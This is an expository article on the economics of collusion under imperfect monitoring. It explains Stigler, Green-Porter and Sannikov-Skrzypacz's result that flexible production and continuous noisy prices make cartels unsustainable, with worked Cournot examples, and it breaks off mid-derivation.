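# Why collusion fails when actions are flexible and information arrives continuously

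## How can rivals enforce an agreement when they cannot see each other's actions?

Collusion is an agreement between competing firms, spoken or unspoken, to produce less or charge more than they would if each pursued only its own profit. Firms that collude form a cartel. Courts do not enforce such agreements, and antitrust law in most countries forbids them, so a cartel lasts only while each member finds it profitable to comply. Economists study this problem with the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to what happened earlier.

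Much of the theory about enforcing such agreements concerns how quickly players can react and how much they can see. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved that two firms cannot collude at all if they can change output very often and see only a price that depends on their total output and continuous random noise. Their argument also covers partners who share a profit and cannot observe each other's effort. It raises the question of whether rivals can sustain any agreement to hold back when they cannot see if the others are complying, including an agreement among AI developers not to train or release a model as long as their rivals refrain too.

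### Two firms and one price

Suppose two firms sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition.

If its rival produces q′, a firm that produces q earns q(1 − q − q′), which is highest when q = (1 − q′)/2. Both firms follow that rule only when each produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so this is an equilibrium. The one-shot equilibrium payoff is therefore 1/9, which is what each firm earns if both best-respond in every period.

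A monopolist in the same market would produce 1/2, charge 1/2 and earn 1/4. So if the two firms each produced 1/4, they would earn 1/8 apiece, 12.5 percent more than by competing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9*, which uses the same market, gives 1/8 each as the highest equal payoff the two firms can earn.

Each firm has an incentive to break an agreement to produce 1/4, because if it expects its rival to produce 1/4, it does best by producing 3/8.

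| | Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Monopoly split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 8/64 (0.125) | 8/64 (0.125) |
| Firm 1 cheats | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 (0.141) | 6/64 (0.094) |

A firm that cheats earns an extra 1/64, and the other firm loses twice that. Each firm knows this and knows that the other does too, so the agreement is worthless if they meet only once.

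### When everyone sees everything

Suppose for now that the firms compete repeatedly and can see each other's output, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. They can agree to produce 1/4 each until one of them cheats, and 1/3 each forever after. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on how much they care about the future. The discount rate, r, measures how much less they value future payoffs than present ones. A dollar received in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, so patient firms have a low r.

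Let π be what cooperation pays each firm over and above the one-shot equilibrium payoff, and let g be the further gain from cheating. Let t be the time the other firm needs to react. A firm that cooperates collects π for ever. A firm that cheats collects π + g for a time t and nothing extra after that. In present value the first stream is worth π/r and the second (π + g)(1 − e^(−rt))/r, so cooperation is the better choice when

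(π + g)(1 − e^(−rt)) ≤ π, which rearranges to rt ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

In the example, π is 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72 and g is 1/64, so rt must be no more than ln(17/9), or about 0.64. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the firms can sustain the full monopoly split even if each takes just over six years to respond to the other's cheating. MIT OpenCourseWare states the same threshold as a discount factor δ (the present value of one dollar received a period from now) of at least 9/17.

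The condition contains r and t only as a product, so halving the reaction time helps the agreement exactly as much as halving the discount rate. The reaction time consists of the period length, Δ, which is the time an action stays fixed before a player can change it, and any delay before news of the action reaches the rival. Players with flexible actions have a small Δ. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period and a shorter reporting lag. It shows that under perfect monitoring the three are equivalent and always help the agreement.

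Under this arrangement, the rivals also lose nothing to punishment, because nobody cheats and so nobody ever has to carry out the threat.

### Secret price cuts

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the central difficulty of collusion is policing the agreement, which is a problem of information. A cartel member who can break the agreement secretly earns more than one who keeps it, and the obvious way to break it is to offer a large customer a secret discount.

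Stigler supposed that rivals have some small chance p of hearing about any one secret discount. If a firm gives discounts to n customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, that chance is 0.634 for 100 customers and 0.99996 for 1,000. A firm therefore can't secretly undercut its rivals with many small buyers, but it may well be able to do so with a few big ones. In government purchasing, officials open sealed bids in public and identify each bidder's price. This gives a cartel nearly perfect monitoring, and Stigler predicted that collusion would work better there.

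Elsewhere the firms have to rely on circumstantial evidence. A seller that loses regular customers may not know whether a rival lured them away with a discount or they left by chance, as a few always do. In one of Stigler's calculations, a firm becomes suspicious when its losses exceed the average by more than one standard deviation (the usual measure of random spread) and a particular rival's gain from those losses exceeds its expected share by more than one standard deviation. He estimated that both happen together by chance about 10 percent of the time. The test also misses some cheating. With two sellers and customers who return 95 percent of the time, a cheat could add about 3.1 percent to its sales unnoticed in a market of 100 buyers, and about half that, 1.5 percent, in a market of 400.

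*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the seller's position to that of a dice player trying to judge whether the die is loaded. With a fair die, the player would expect to lose 30 percent of rounds, or about 15 of 50. Losing 20 or more of 50 would still happen by chance about one time in twelve, so it would be rash to accuse anyone. Losing 40 or more of 100 is more suspicious, because it would happen only about one time in fifty. If the player loses 400 of 1,000, bad luck is no longer a serious explanation. The loss rate is 40 percent in all three cases, but the evidence that the die is loaded gets stronger as the number of rounds grows.

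Stigler thought that detecting price cuts would largely be enough to enforce an agreement, since rivals match a cut once they know of it and the gain disappears. If detection is slow and incomplete, he added, the cartel must keep its price close to the competitive level so that members have little to gain by cheating. He left open how firms should act when the evidence of cheating is only suggestive.

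### Price wars that nobody caused

Twenty years later, Green and Porter (1984) gave an answer in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. They had in mind the American railroad cartel of the 1880s. In their model, each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not the other firms' output. The price depends on total output and on random swings in demand that no firm observes directly. This is called imperfect public monitoring, because players all see the same noisy signal of each other's actions but not the actions themselves.

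The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above it, they produce their restricted outputs. When the price falls below it, they all produce their Cournot outputs for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price during that time, and then return to their restricted outputs. Each firm's plan depends only on past prices, which every firm can see. An equilibrium in which players' strategies depend only on such shared signals is called a public equilibrium.

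A firm that overproduces sells more today, but it pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. It gains nothing by producing a little more when the extra profit just equals the extra expected loss from setting off a war. If the firms choose the price that triggers a war and the length of the war so that this holds, none of them cheats.

Price wars still happen when no firm cheats, because a week of weak demand can push the price below the trigger even if every firm produces its agreed output. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so it knows that the low price came from demand, yet they all start the price war anyway. If they didn't, a low price would carry no penalty, overproduction would be safe, and the restraint that made the firms trust each other would no longer be in anyone's interest. No single firm can gain by staying out of the war, because producing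 the Cournot quantity is the best response to rivals who are doing the same.

The cost of this appears in a short piece of bookkeeping. Let F be the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a period when nobody has cheated, and let normal production resume T periods after such a fall. Let π again be the gain from a collusive period over a Cournot one. The present value of belonging to the cartel, above what the firm would earn from Cournot competition for ever, is

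π / [1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F].

With perfect monitoring, F would be zero and the value would be π/(1 − δ). The extra term in the denominator reflects the profit lost to price wars. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, F = 0.025 and T = 11. Collusion then lasts 40 weeks on average and each price war lasts ten, so there is roughly one war a year and the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though no firm has cheated.

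In Green and Porter's account, a sharp fall in price followed by a sharp recovery can come from a cartel that is working as intended. Economists had earlier tended to read this pattern as a cartel collapsing and re-forming, and some concluded that antitrust authorities did not need to intervene in markets where it occurred.

A punishment triggered when nobody cheated is a false alarm, or type I error. A smoke detector makes the same mistake when burnt toast sets it off. Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it may then miss a fire.

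### The best scheme has two regimes

There may be better ways to run a cartel than trigger prices and fixed-length price wars. Firms could make a price war longer after a very low price than after a slightly low one, or start one only when the last twenty prices, taken together, were bad enough. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) looked for the best of all symmetric schemes, in which the firms always act alike. They found that the firms need only two output levels and two sets of prices.

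In the collusive regime, the firms produce less than the Cournot quantity. They decide whether to switch regimes based only on the most recent price. If it falls in the suspicious range, they switch to the price-war regime, where they produce far more than the Cournot quantity until a price falls in the other set and they return to the collusive regime.

Firms do better to save the harshest available punishment for the most incriminating prices than to use graduated penalties. Pearce explained why in a 1992 text quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (yyasuda, 2005). If the firms softened the punishment, they would have to apply it to a wider range of prices to keep the same deterrent, and the added prices would be weaker evidence of cheating. After each period the firms therefore either begin the worst equilibrium or restart the best one from the beginning, and after a restart,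 earlier periods no longer affect what they do.

This structure makes it possible to put a price on false alarms. Let u be what a firm earns in a collusive period, v its average payoff under the whole scheme, and w its average payoff once a price war begins. Let α be the chance of an alarm when nobody cheats and β the chance when somebody does. The scheme's payoff is a weighted average of today and the future:

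v = (1 − δ)u + δ[(1 − α)v + αw].

Sannikov and Skrzypacz build their proof on this equation, with w set at zero, the harshest punishment conceivable. For cheating not to pay, the gain today must be no larger than the added risk of losing v − w:

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(β − α)(v − w).

Together the two lines give

v ≤ u − g/(ℓ − 1), where ℓ = β/α.

The quantity ℓ is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable a signal is if someone cheated than if nobody did. Here the signal is the alarm. The firms earn their collusive profit minus a charge for false alarms, and that charge depends on how much they are tempted and how well the alarm tells guilt from innocence. In the two-firm market the monopoly split gives u = 1/8 and g = 1/64. If cheating makes an alarm five times as probable, the firms can earn at most 0.121 each, which is most of the way from 0.111 to 0.125. If it makes an alarm only 2.125 times as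 probable, the charge eats the entire gain and they might as well compete. (They could also settle for a milder restriction of output, which lowers u and g together.)

The severity of the price war has dropped out of the final line, but it still matters because firms can fight a harsher war less often. If they fight only after the most extreme prices, their alarm has a higher likelihood ratio.

### Burning value, moving value and two kinds of news

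A price war deters cheating by hurting every firm, including those that did not cheat. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, call this value burning and distinguish it from transfers, which move payoff from one player to another, in money or in future advantage, without reducing the total. A parent who cancels the family holiday over a broken vase is burning value, while one who takes pocket money from one child and gives it to the other is making a transfer. Transfers are less wasteful because even a mistaken one leaves the total payoff unchanged, but they normally require attribution, the ability to tell from the signals which player deviated. Attribution is impossible in Green and Porter's market because a low price looks the same whichever firm caused it.

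It also matters how information arrives. A Brownian signal is a continuous noisy path that reveals almost nothing at any instant. A dieter's weight behaves roughly like this, since the change from yesterday is mostly noise but the change over three months is informative. A Poisson signal consists of separate, sudden events at random times, like telephone calls from a child's school. Bad-news signals are events that cheating makes more frequent, such as a call about a missed lesson, and good-news signals are events that cheating makes rarer, such as a call about a prize. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give the example of a team whose members continuously see how close a project is to completion and also learn from occasional breakdowns or accidents. Paul Lévy proved that news can always be split into a Brownian part and a part made of jumps if players' actions stay the same and each stretch of news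 is independent of the last and follows the same distribution.

In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's 2007 model, the price is Brownian. Its average over Δ years is 1 − Q plus a random error with standard deviation σ/√Δ, where σ is 0.03 in their numerical example. Cheating on the monopoly split lowers the expected price from 1/2 to 3/8. Over a year, that drop is about four standard deviations, and an average price of 3/8 is nearly 6,000 times as probable if a firm cheated all year as if nobody did. Over a day, the standard deviation is 0.57, so the same drop is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an average price of 3/8 is only 1.02 times as probable under cheating.

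Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that when firms cannot see each other's output, reacting faster destroys a collusive agreement beyond some point, although it always helps when they can. This happens even though faster reaction reduces the temptation to cheat much more than it weakens the evidence. If firms that used to set their output once a year begin to set it every day, a cheat has a day's head start instead of a year's, which divides the profit from one period of cheating by 365. The evidence available at each decision gets worse only by a factor of the square root of 365, or about 19.

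## Why does collusion fail when output can change at any time and prices are continuously noisy?

To deter cheating, the firms must accept a risk of false alarm at each decision that is roughly proportional to the temptation to cheat divided by the quality of the evidence. Reacting daily instead of yearly shrinks the temptation 365-fold and weakens the evidence only 19-fold, so the risk at each decision falls by a factor of 365/19, or about 19. But the firms now judge the evidence 365 times as often, so they suffer about 19 times as many false alarms a year.

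Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that as the period length Δ shrinks towards zero, the losses from false alarms cancel out everything the firms could gain by colluding.

### The model

Two firms sell the same product indefinitely and discount future profit at the rate r. At times 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, each firm privately chooses an output rate and keeps it until the next decision. At the end of each period, both firms see the average price over that period, with a normally distributed random error that has the standard deviation σ/√Δ given earlier.

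The errors come from the same Brownian path, whatever the period length. A firm that produces at a steady rate for a year therefore faces the same uncertainty about its annual revenue whether it makes one decision or 365, so any difference between the two cases comes from flexibility alone. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also assume that extra output adds less and less to the industry's revenue, and that no firm would ever want to produce at full capacity. These assumptions guarantee that the one-shot game has a single equilibrium, in which both firms produce the same amount.

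The result rests on three conditions:

- Information arrives continuously, without sudden events. By Lévy's theorem, the price shocks must then be Brownian, so the bell curve follows from this condition and is not a separate assumption.
- The firms can adjust output quickly, so Δ is small.
- The price depends only on total output, so attribution is impossible.

Under these conditions, the most the firms can earn in any public equilibrium without randomized choices approaches the one-shot equilibrium payoff as Δ approaches zero. The dependence on total output is needed only to rule out schemes in which the firms take turns or pay each other. For firms that always act alike, continuous information and quick output adjustment are enough to rule out collusion, and the proof for that case contains most of the idea.

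### How many false alarms does deterrence take?

Sannikov and Skrzypacz start with assumptions that make collusion as easy as possible. They keep the two-regime scheme of Abreu and colleagues, but assume that a price war leaves each firm with zero profit forever. This is the harshest possible punishment, because a firm can always secure zero by producing nothing. They also require the cartel to deter only one kind of cheating, switching to the output that is most profitable in the short run. Real cartels have weaker punishments and more kinds of cheating to deter, so if collusion fails under these assumptions, it fails for them too.

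In the two-firm market of the previous section, a firm that cheats on the monopoly split gains an extra 1/64 a year while it cheats, or Δ/64 over a period of Δ years. A price war costs the firm all its future profit, which is worth 0.125/0.10 = 1.25 at a discount rate of 10 percent. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if it raises the chance of a price war by at least (Δ/64)/1.25. The required increase is 1.25 percentage points with yearly decisions and about 1 in 29,000 with daily decisions.

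The required increase is of order Δ, so it shrinks in proportion to the length of the period. If the period becomes a hundred times shorter, the increase becomes a hundred times smaller, while a quantity of order √Δ becomes only ten times smaller. The rest of the proof depends on this difference in rates.

To deter cheating with as few false alarms as possible, the firms should again start by punishing the prices that most strongly suggest cheating, and add others only until the deterrence is sufficient. With bell-curve noise, the likelihood ratio of cheating to not cheating rises as the price falls, so the best test is a cutoff, with full punishment for any price below it and none above. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove this in their Lemma 3. The cutoff is never above the midpoint between the expected price when nobody cheats and the expected price when somebody does, because prices above that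 midpoint are more likely when nobody cheats.

Average prices follow a bell curve when nobody cheats, and the curve shifts slightly to the left when somebody does. A price war starts if the average price falls below a cutoff. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a war by the area of the thin strip of the curve that the shift pushes across the cutoff.

The strip's width, in standard deviations, is the fall in price divided by σ/√Δ, which is of order √Δ. Its area has to be of order Δ, so its height, which is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, must also be of order √Δ.

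A false alarm occurs when the price lands anywhere in the tail beyond the cutoff even though no firm has cheated, and the tail is much larger than the strip. If the cutoff is z standard deviations below the mean, the area of the tail is roughly the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by z. As the period shrinks, z grows very slowly. At the monopoly split, it is 2.9 with yearly decisions and only 3.7 with daily ones. So the chance of a false alarm shrinks almost as slowly as √Δ. More precisely, for any ε > 0, this chance exceeds some constant times Δ raised to the power 0.5 + ε once Δ is small enough (Lemma 2).

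In each period of length Δ, the firms gain an amount of order Δ by producing less than in the one-shot equilibrium, and they lose an amount of order √Δ to the risk of an unjustified price war. The ratio of loss to gain grows like 1/√Δ as Δ shrinks, so when periods are short enough, any given restriction of output costs more to enforce than it brings in. Firms that can change output more often can sustain only a milder restriction, and in the limit they can sustain none (Proposition 1).

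The previous section showed that the firms' payoff is at most u − g/(ℓ − 1), where ℓ is the probability of an alarm if a firm cheats divided by its probability if none does. For a given restriction of output, ℓ falls towards 1 as the period shrinks, so the loss from false alarms, g/(ℓ − 1), grows without limit.

### Why not punish only the most damning prices?

In the tails of a bell curve, a price can be arbitrarily strong evidence of cheating. The firms could try to set the cutoff so low that the price would almost never reach it when no one has cheated.

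This does work in some other settings. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, recall James Mirrlees's 1974 result about an employer who sees only the noisy outcomes of a worker's effort. If there is no limit to the penalty, the employer can reserve a ruinous one for extremely bad outcomes. The worker then makes nearly the ideal effort and almost never incurs the penalty.

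A cartel's penalties are limited, because a firm can't lose more than its future profits. A limited penalty deters cheating only if cheating makes the penalty noticeably more likely, and cheating barely changes the chance of an event that almost never happens. In the two-firm market, an average price of 3/8 over a whole year was nearly 6,000 times as probable if a firm had cheated. For a single day's average price to be equally strong evidence of cheating, it would have to be about 40 standard deviations below normal, which is so unlikely that a penalty tied to it wouldn't deter any firm.

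Fudenberg and Levine generalize the conflict to a game in which one long-lived player faces a succession of opponents who each play only once. Here too, the only way to give the long-lived player incentives is to burn value. They find that cooperation survives very short periods only if cheating raises the probability of an alarm by a large enough fraction and also raises the chance of punishment at least in proportion to the length of the period. No cutoff meets both conditions when the noise is normally distributed and cheating shifts its mean but not its variance. A low cutoff makes the alarm informative enough, but the added chance of punishment shrinks too fast as periods get shorter. A higher cutoff keeps that added chance large enough but makes the alarm too uninformative.

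### Why can't the firms wait for better evidence?

A year of daily prices contains as much information as one yearly average. A cartel whose members set output every day might therefore agree to ignore daily prices and judge only the average over a longer period.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain the failure by comparing firms that move every Δ with firms that move every 2Δ. Over two consecutive periods of length Δ, firms that move every Δ test each period's price separately and start a price war if either is too low. Firms that move every 2Δ could do the same and get about the same deterrence, but they can also test the average of the two prices. A very low price is then less likely to start a war if the other is high, while two fairly low prices can start one even if neither would have alone. Because these firms' output is the same in both periods, the average contains all the information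 about output in the two prices, and testing it produces fewer false alarms for the same deterrence.

The slower firms face twice the temptation at each decision, but when Δ is small the better test outweighs this. In the two-firm market, if the firms try to hold the monopoly split with the harshest possible punishment, the chance of an unjustified price war each year is about 1.9 percent with 100 decisions a year and 1.3 percent with 50.

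Now suppose that firms that can change output every day agree to judge only the average price over two days. Both see the first day's price before choosing their output for the second. They produce more if that price was high, because a price war is then unlikely, and less if it was low, to avoid a war. Each firm therefore knows on the first day that if its overproduction pushes the price down, its rival will help bring the average back up. It keeps all the profit from overproducing but bears only part of the cost of raising the average again, so both firms overproduce on the first day and the agreement fails.

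Two flatmates would have the same problem if they had to pay a penalty whenever their electricity use over two months exceeded a limit, and could read the meter after the first month. Whoever runs the heater in the first month gets all the warmth, but both have to use less electricity in the second.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that more flexibility makes a single decision-maker better off, but that a cartel fails because each firm expects the other to share the cost of avoiding punishment. This is also why the best symmetric scheme uses only the most recent price. The firms would like to combine evidence from prices over time, but they can't stop each other from reacting to it in the meantime.

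### The example in numbers

The two-firm market illustrates how quickly collusion becomes worthless. As before, the price is 1 − Q plus noise, r is 0.10 and σ is 0.03. Suppose each firm produces q, the price cutoff is z standard deviations below the mean, and a price war reduces both firms' profits to zero for ever.

If a firm produces slightly more than q, its profit rises at the rate 1 − 3q per extra unit. The expected price falls by the same amount as output rises, so the chance of a price war rises at the rate φ(z)·√Δ/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. A war would cost the firm its whole payoff v. The firm has no reason to produce more if the two effects balance:

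v·φ(z)·√Δ/σ = rΔ(1 − 3q).

A threat of a price war that deters slight cheating also deters heavier cheating here. A firm that doubles its excess output gains less than twice as much, because it also drives down the price on everything else it sells. The added risk of a war more than doubles as long as the expected price stays above the cutoff, because the bell curve rises toward its center. Cheating heavy enough to push the expected price below the cutoff makes a war more likely than not, which costs the firm far more than it could gain.

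Let G be the chance of a false alarm at each decision, which is the area of the bell curve more than z standard deviations below the mean. The firms' payoff is then

v = q(1 − 2q) / (1 + G/(rΔ)).

The numerator is the profit from restricting output. G/Δ is the expected number of false alarms per year, and the denominator shows how large that number is relative to the discount rate. If false alarms occurred at 10 percent a year, the same as the discount rate, they would halve the cartel's value.

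If the firms split the monopoly output and make decisions yearly, the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and √Δ/σ is 33.3. With v close to 0.123, φ(z) must be about 0.0061, so the cutoff is 2.89 standard deviations below the mean. When no firm cheats, the price falls that low about once in 520 years. The payoff is 0.125/1.019, or 0.1226, so the firms keep nearly all the gains from colluding.

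The table repeats the calculation for faster decisions. It also shows how much the firms can earn if they choose the best output for each period length and don't insist on the monopoly split.

| Decisions per year | Chance of a false alarm per year, at the monopoly split | Each firm earns at the monopoly split | Best output for each firm | Each firm earns at the best output | Gain over competing |
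|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.1226 | 0.258 | 0.1228 | 10.5% |
| 12 | 0.62% | 0.1177 | 0.273 | 0.1188 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.1053 | 0.308 | 0.1128 | 1.5% |
| 365 | 4.1% | 0.0886 | 0.333 | 0.1111 | 0.002% |

Going from one decision a year to 100 makes false alarms ten times as frequent, consistent with growth in the square root of the number of decisions. With 100 decisions a year, firms that insist on the monopoly split already earn less than the 0.111 they would get by competing. With daily decisions they earn a fifth less. They can avoid this loss by restricting output less, but with daily decisions collusion then gains them almost nothing, because the best they can do is produce almost exactly the one-shot quantity of 1/3.

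The two equations also show why collusion fails even if the firms restrict output only modestly. Let y = 1 − 3q, which is zero in the one-shot equilibrium and 1/4 at the monopoly split. Each firm's profit is (1 + y − 2y²)/9, so a slight restriction raises it by a fraction y, while false alarms reduce it by a fraction of roughly y·σ/(z·v·√Δ). Both effects are proportional to y, so a smaller restriction doesn't in itself help. Restricting output pays only if the cutoff's distance below the mean, z standard deviations, is greater than about σ/(v√Δ). This minimum is just 0.3 with yearly decisions, which is easy to meet, but it rises to 2.7 with 100 decisions a year, 5.2 with daily decisions and 25 with hourly decisions. A cutoff that far below the mean can deter only a tiny temptation to cheat, and the temptation is tiny only if the firms hardly restrict their output at all.

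Sannikov and Skrzypacz computed upper and lower limits on what the firms can earn in this market at each period length. They used the zero-profit punishment for the upper limit, as in the table, and a permanent return to competition for the lower one. They too found that firms that move 100 times a year can earn at most 0.113 each. That is 1.5 percent more than they would earn by competing, whereas a perfect cartel would gain 12.5 percent.

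### Neither too fast nor too slow

Firms that react very slowly also have trouble colluding, because a cheat can profit for a long time before the others respond. Even under perfect monitoring, the firms could sustain the monopoly split only if they reacted within about six years. The best collusive payoff is therefore hump-shaped in the period length. It starts at the competitive payoff when periods are extremely short, rises as the firms get more evidence for each decision, and falls again when the temptation to cheat in each period becomes too large. In this example, it peaks at a period longer than a year. If the price were less noisy, the peak would come at a shorter period, because the firms could move faster before false alarms became a serious problem.

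The hump can be very narrow. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) constructs a market in which two firms each produce three or four units. Each firm expects a profit of 2 per period if both produce three and 0 if both produce four. If only one produces four, it expects to earn 4 and its rival expects to lose 1. The price in each period has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the discount rate is 10 percent per period.

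If the firms can change their output every period, they can't sustain any collusion, because one noisy price is too little evidence to tell whether someone cheated. If they have to wait three periods, they can't sustain it either, because a cheat profits for too long. They can collude if they can change output only every two periods, provided they start a price war when the average price over those periods falls below a cutoff between 4.76 and 5.06. The expected price is 6 if both comply and 5 if one cheats. Even with the lowest of these cutoffs, about 9 percent of decisions end in a false alarm, which costs the firms more than a quarter of what they would earn if they could trust each other completely.

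### Prices that behave like real prices

The simple model produces unrealistic prices. With daily decisions, the average price has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the monopoly price. The cutoff that enforces the monopoly split is about −1.6, a negative price that no real seller would charge. Collusion might therefore fail only because the noise in the model becomes unrealistically large.

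Sannikov and Skrzypacz answer this with a second model, in which prices change gradually. The next period's price is the current price, plus a small movement towards the long-run price for current output, plus a random shock. Over a period of length Δ, the shock has a standard deviation of order √Δ, so it now gets smaller as the period shrinks.

Collusion fails in this model even though a chart of the price shows whether the firms are colluding. The price hovers around one level when they collude and around a clearly lower one when they compete. But that level reflects what both firms have produced over a long time, so it doesn't show whether one of them is cheating at this moment. A firm that overproduces for one short period moves the price by an amount of order Δ, against noise of order √Δ. The ratio between the two is of order √Δ, as in the simple model, so the test that deters cheating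 again produces too many false alarms.

The benchmark for competition has to change too, because the profit from any given output now depends on the current price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz use the best Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm bases its output only on the current price. Their Proposition 5 is that the best symmetric collusive payoff approaches this benchmark at every price as Δ shrinks. They sketch the proof, assuming that payoffs vary smoothly with the price.

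One can also rule out negative prices directly within the simple model. Suppose the market quotes a price every second that is a positive function of an underlying noisy signal. The firms can recover the signal from each price, average the signals over the period and apply the same cutoff test as before, so the result doesn't change.

Fudenberg and Levine show that whether cooperation survives as periods get shorter depends on how fast the noise shrinks compared with the effect of cheating. The absolute size of the noise makes no difference in the limit. In their model, the effect of cheating over a period of length Δ shrinks in proportion to Δ, while the noise shrinks in proportion to Δ raised to some power. A power of one half gives Brownian noise. For any power below one, cooperation collapses as the periods get shorter, even when the power is high enough for the noise to vanish in the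 limit. If the power is exactly one, so that the noise shrinks as fast as the effect of cheating, patient players can cooperate almost perfectly.

All these results assume that cheating changes the signal's average but not its variability. Fudenberg and Levine call this a knife-edge case, at least when the long-lived player has only two actions. If cheating makes the signal even slightly more variable, very high and very low values both become evidence of cheating, and patient players can again come close to full cooperation however short the periods are. The theorem would therefore not cover a market in which secret overproduction also made prices more erratic.

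### Rising costs and shared work

In the basic model, each extra unit costs the same to produce. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show in their Proposition 3 that firms that always act alike still can't collude if each extra unit costs more than the last. The proof requires only that each firm would gain by producing more whenever both produce less than in the one-shot equilibrium, and this remains true when costs rise. Rising costs do matter for schemes in which the firms produce different amounts, especially when one firm has reached its capacity.

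The argument also applies to partnerships. Suppose two partners share the profits of a business. Each privately chooses how hard to work, and both see only the total profit, which depends on their combined effort and continuous noise. Each partner bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so both work less than would be best for them together. They could agree to work harder and to stop cooperating for a while if profits fall too low. The problem is like that of Green and Porter's cartel, but with too little effort instead of too much output. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that if the partners see profits continuously and can change their effort at any time, they can do no better than if each worked only as much as suited itself. They assume that each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, by an amount that doesn't shrink as effort rises.

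In 2010, Sannikov and Skrzypacz extended the central point to two-player games in general. When players act often, they can't use continuous noisy information to decide when to destroy value, though they can still use it to decide on transfers where transfers are possible.

When partners work towards a breakthrough, their progress changes what is left to do, so they aren't playing a repeated game. According to *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021), George Georgiadis observed in 2015 that cooperation under Brownian noise is impossible for them too. If the partners always act alike, no agreement gives them more than they would get if each responded only to the current state of the project.

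## Can side payments or taking turns save the agreement?

The firms might avoid the cost of false alarms by making a suspected cheat pay its rival instead of starting a price war. A mistaken punishment would then only move money from one firm to the other.

Side payments can save the agreement if the firms have separate evidence about each other. In the two-firm market above, the firms want to produce 1/4 each, and a firm that produces more gains at a rate of 1/4 per extra unit. Suppose a noisy meter records each firm's output. Each firm pays its rival 1/4 for every unit its own meter reads above the agreed output, and collects 1/4 for every unit it reads below. A firm then gains nothing by overproducing. Since the meters' errors average out to zero and the firms pay only each other, each firm expects to earn the full 1/8, however noisy the meters are and however often output changes.

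*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that, under certain conditions, players who care enough about the future can achieve almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The main condition is that, for any two players, there is a way of playing the game in which no deviation by one produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by the other. The players can then punish a suspect without using money, by shifting future advantage to someone else.

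*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) sets out a standard test for attribution, called pairwise full rank. The test uses a table with one row for each action firm 1 could take, listing the probability of every signal if firm 2 keeps to the agreement, and corresponding rows for firm 2. The row for both firms complying appears twice, once in each half. Apart from this duplicate, no row may repeat another or be a combination of the others. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, note that a milder condition, which can be met with fewer signals, is enough for a weaker version of the theorem.

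A price that depends only on total output fails the test, because overproduction by either firm gives the same row.

### Why the payments cancel

Suppose the firms use the market price instead of the meters. Firm 1 pays firm 2 an amount k for every unit by which the price falls below 1/2, and collects k for every unit by which it exceeds 1/2. An extra unit of output from either firm lowers the price by one unit, so firm 1's gain from overproducing drops from 1/4 to 1/4 − k per unit. Firm 2 receives the payment, so its gain rises from 1/4 to 1/4 + k. The two gains add up to 1/2 for any k. Setting k = 1/4, for example, eliminates firm 1's gain from cheating but doubles firm 2's.

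If each firm then does what is best for itself, firm 1 produces 1/3 − k and firm 2 produces 1/3 + k. Their total is 2/3, the same as when they compete, so the contract only moves production from one firm to the other.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that more elaborate contracts fail too. Let g(x) be the probability density of a price x when both firms comply, and g′(x) the density when one of them produces ε too much. After a price x, firm 1 expects a future payoff v₁(x) and pays t₁(x), and likewise for firm 2. P(Q) is the expected price at total output Q. Neither firm gains by overproducing if

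rΔ[(q₁ + ε)P(Q + ε) − q₁P(Q)] ≤ ∫ [v₁(x) − t₁(x)] [g(x) − g′(x)] dx

rΔ[(q₂ + ε)P(Q + ε) − q₂P(Q)] ≤ ∫ [v₂(x) − t₂(x)] [g(x) − g′(x)] dx.

The left side of each line is the profit from cheating for one period, and the right side is what the firm can expect to lose because the price is lower. The same g′ appears in both lines because the price responds in the same way to either firm. One can therefore add the lines and divide by two:

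rΔ[(Q/2 + ε)P(Q + ε) − (Q/2)P(Q)] ≤ ∫ ½[v₁(x) + v₂(x)] [g(x) − g′(x)] dx.

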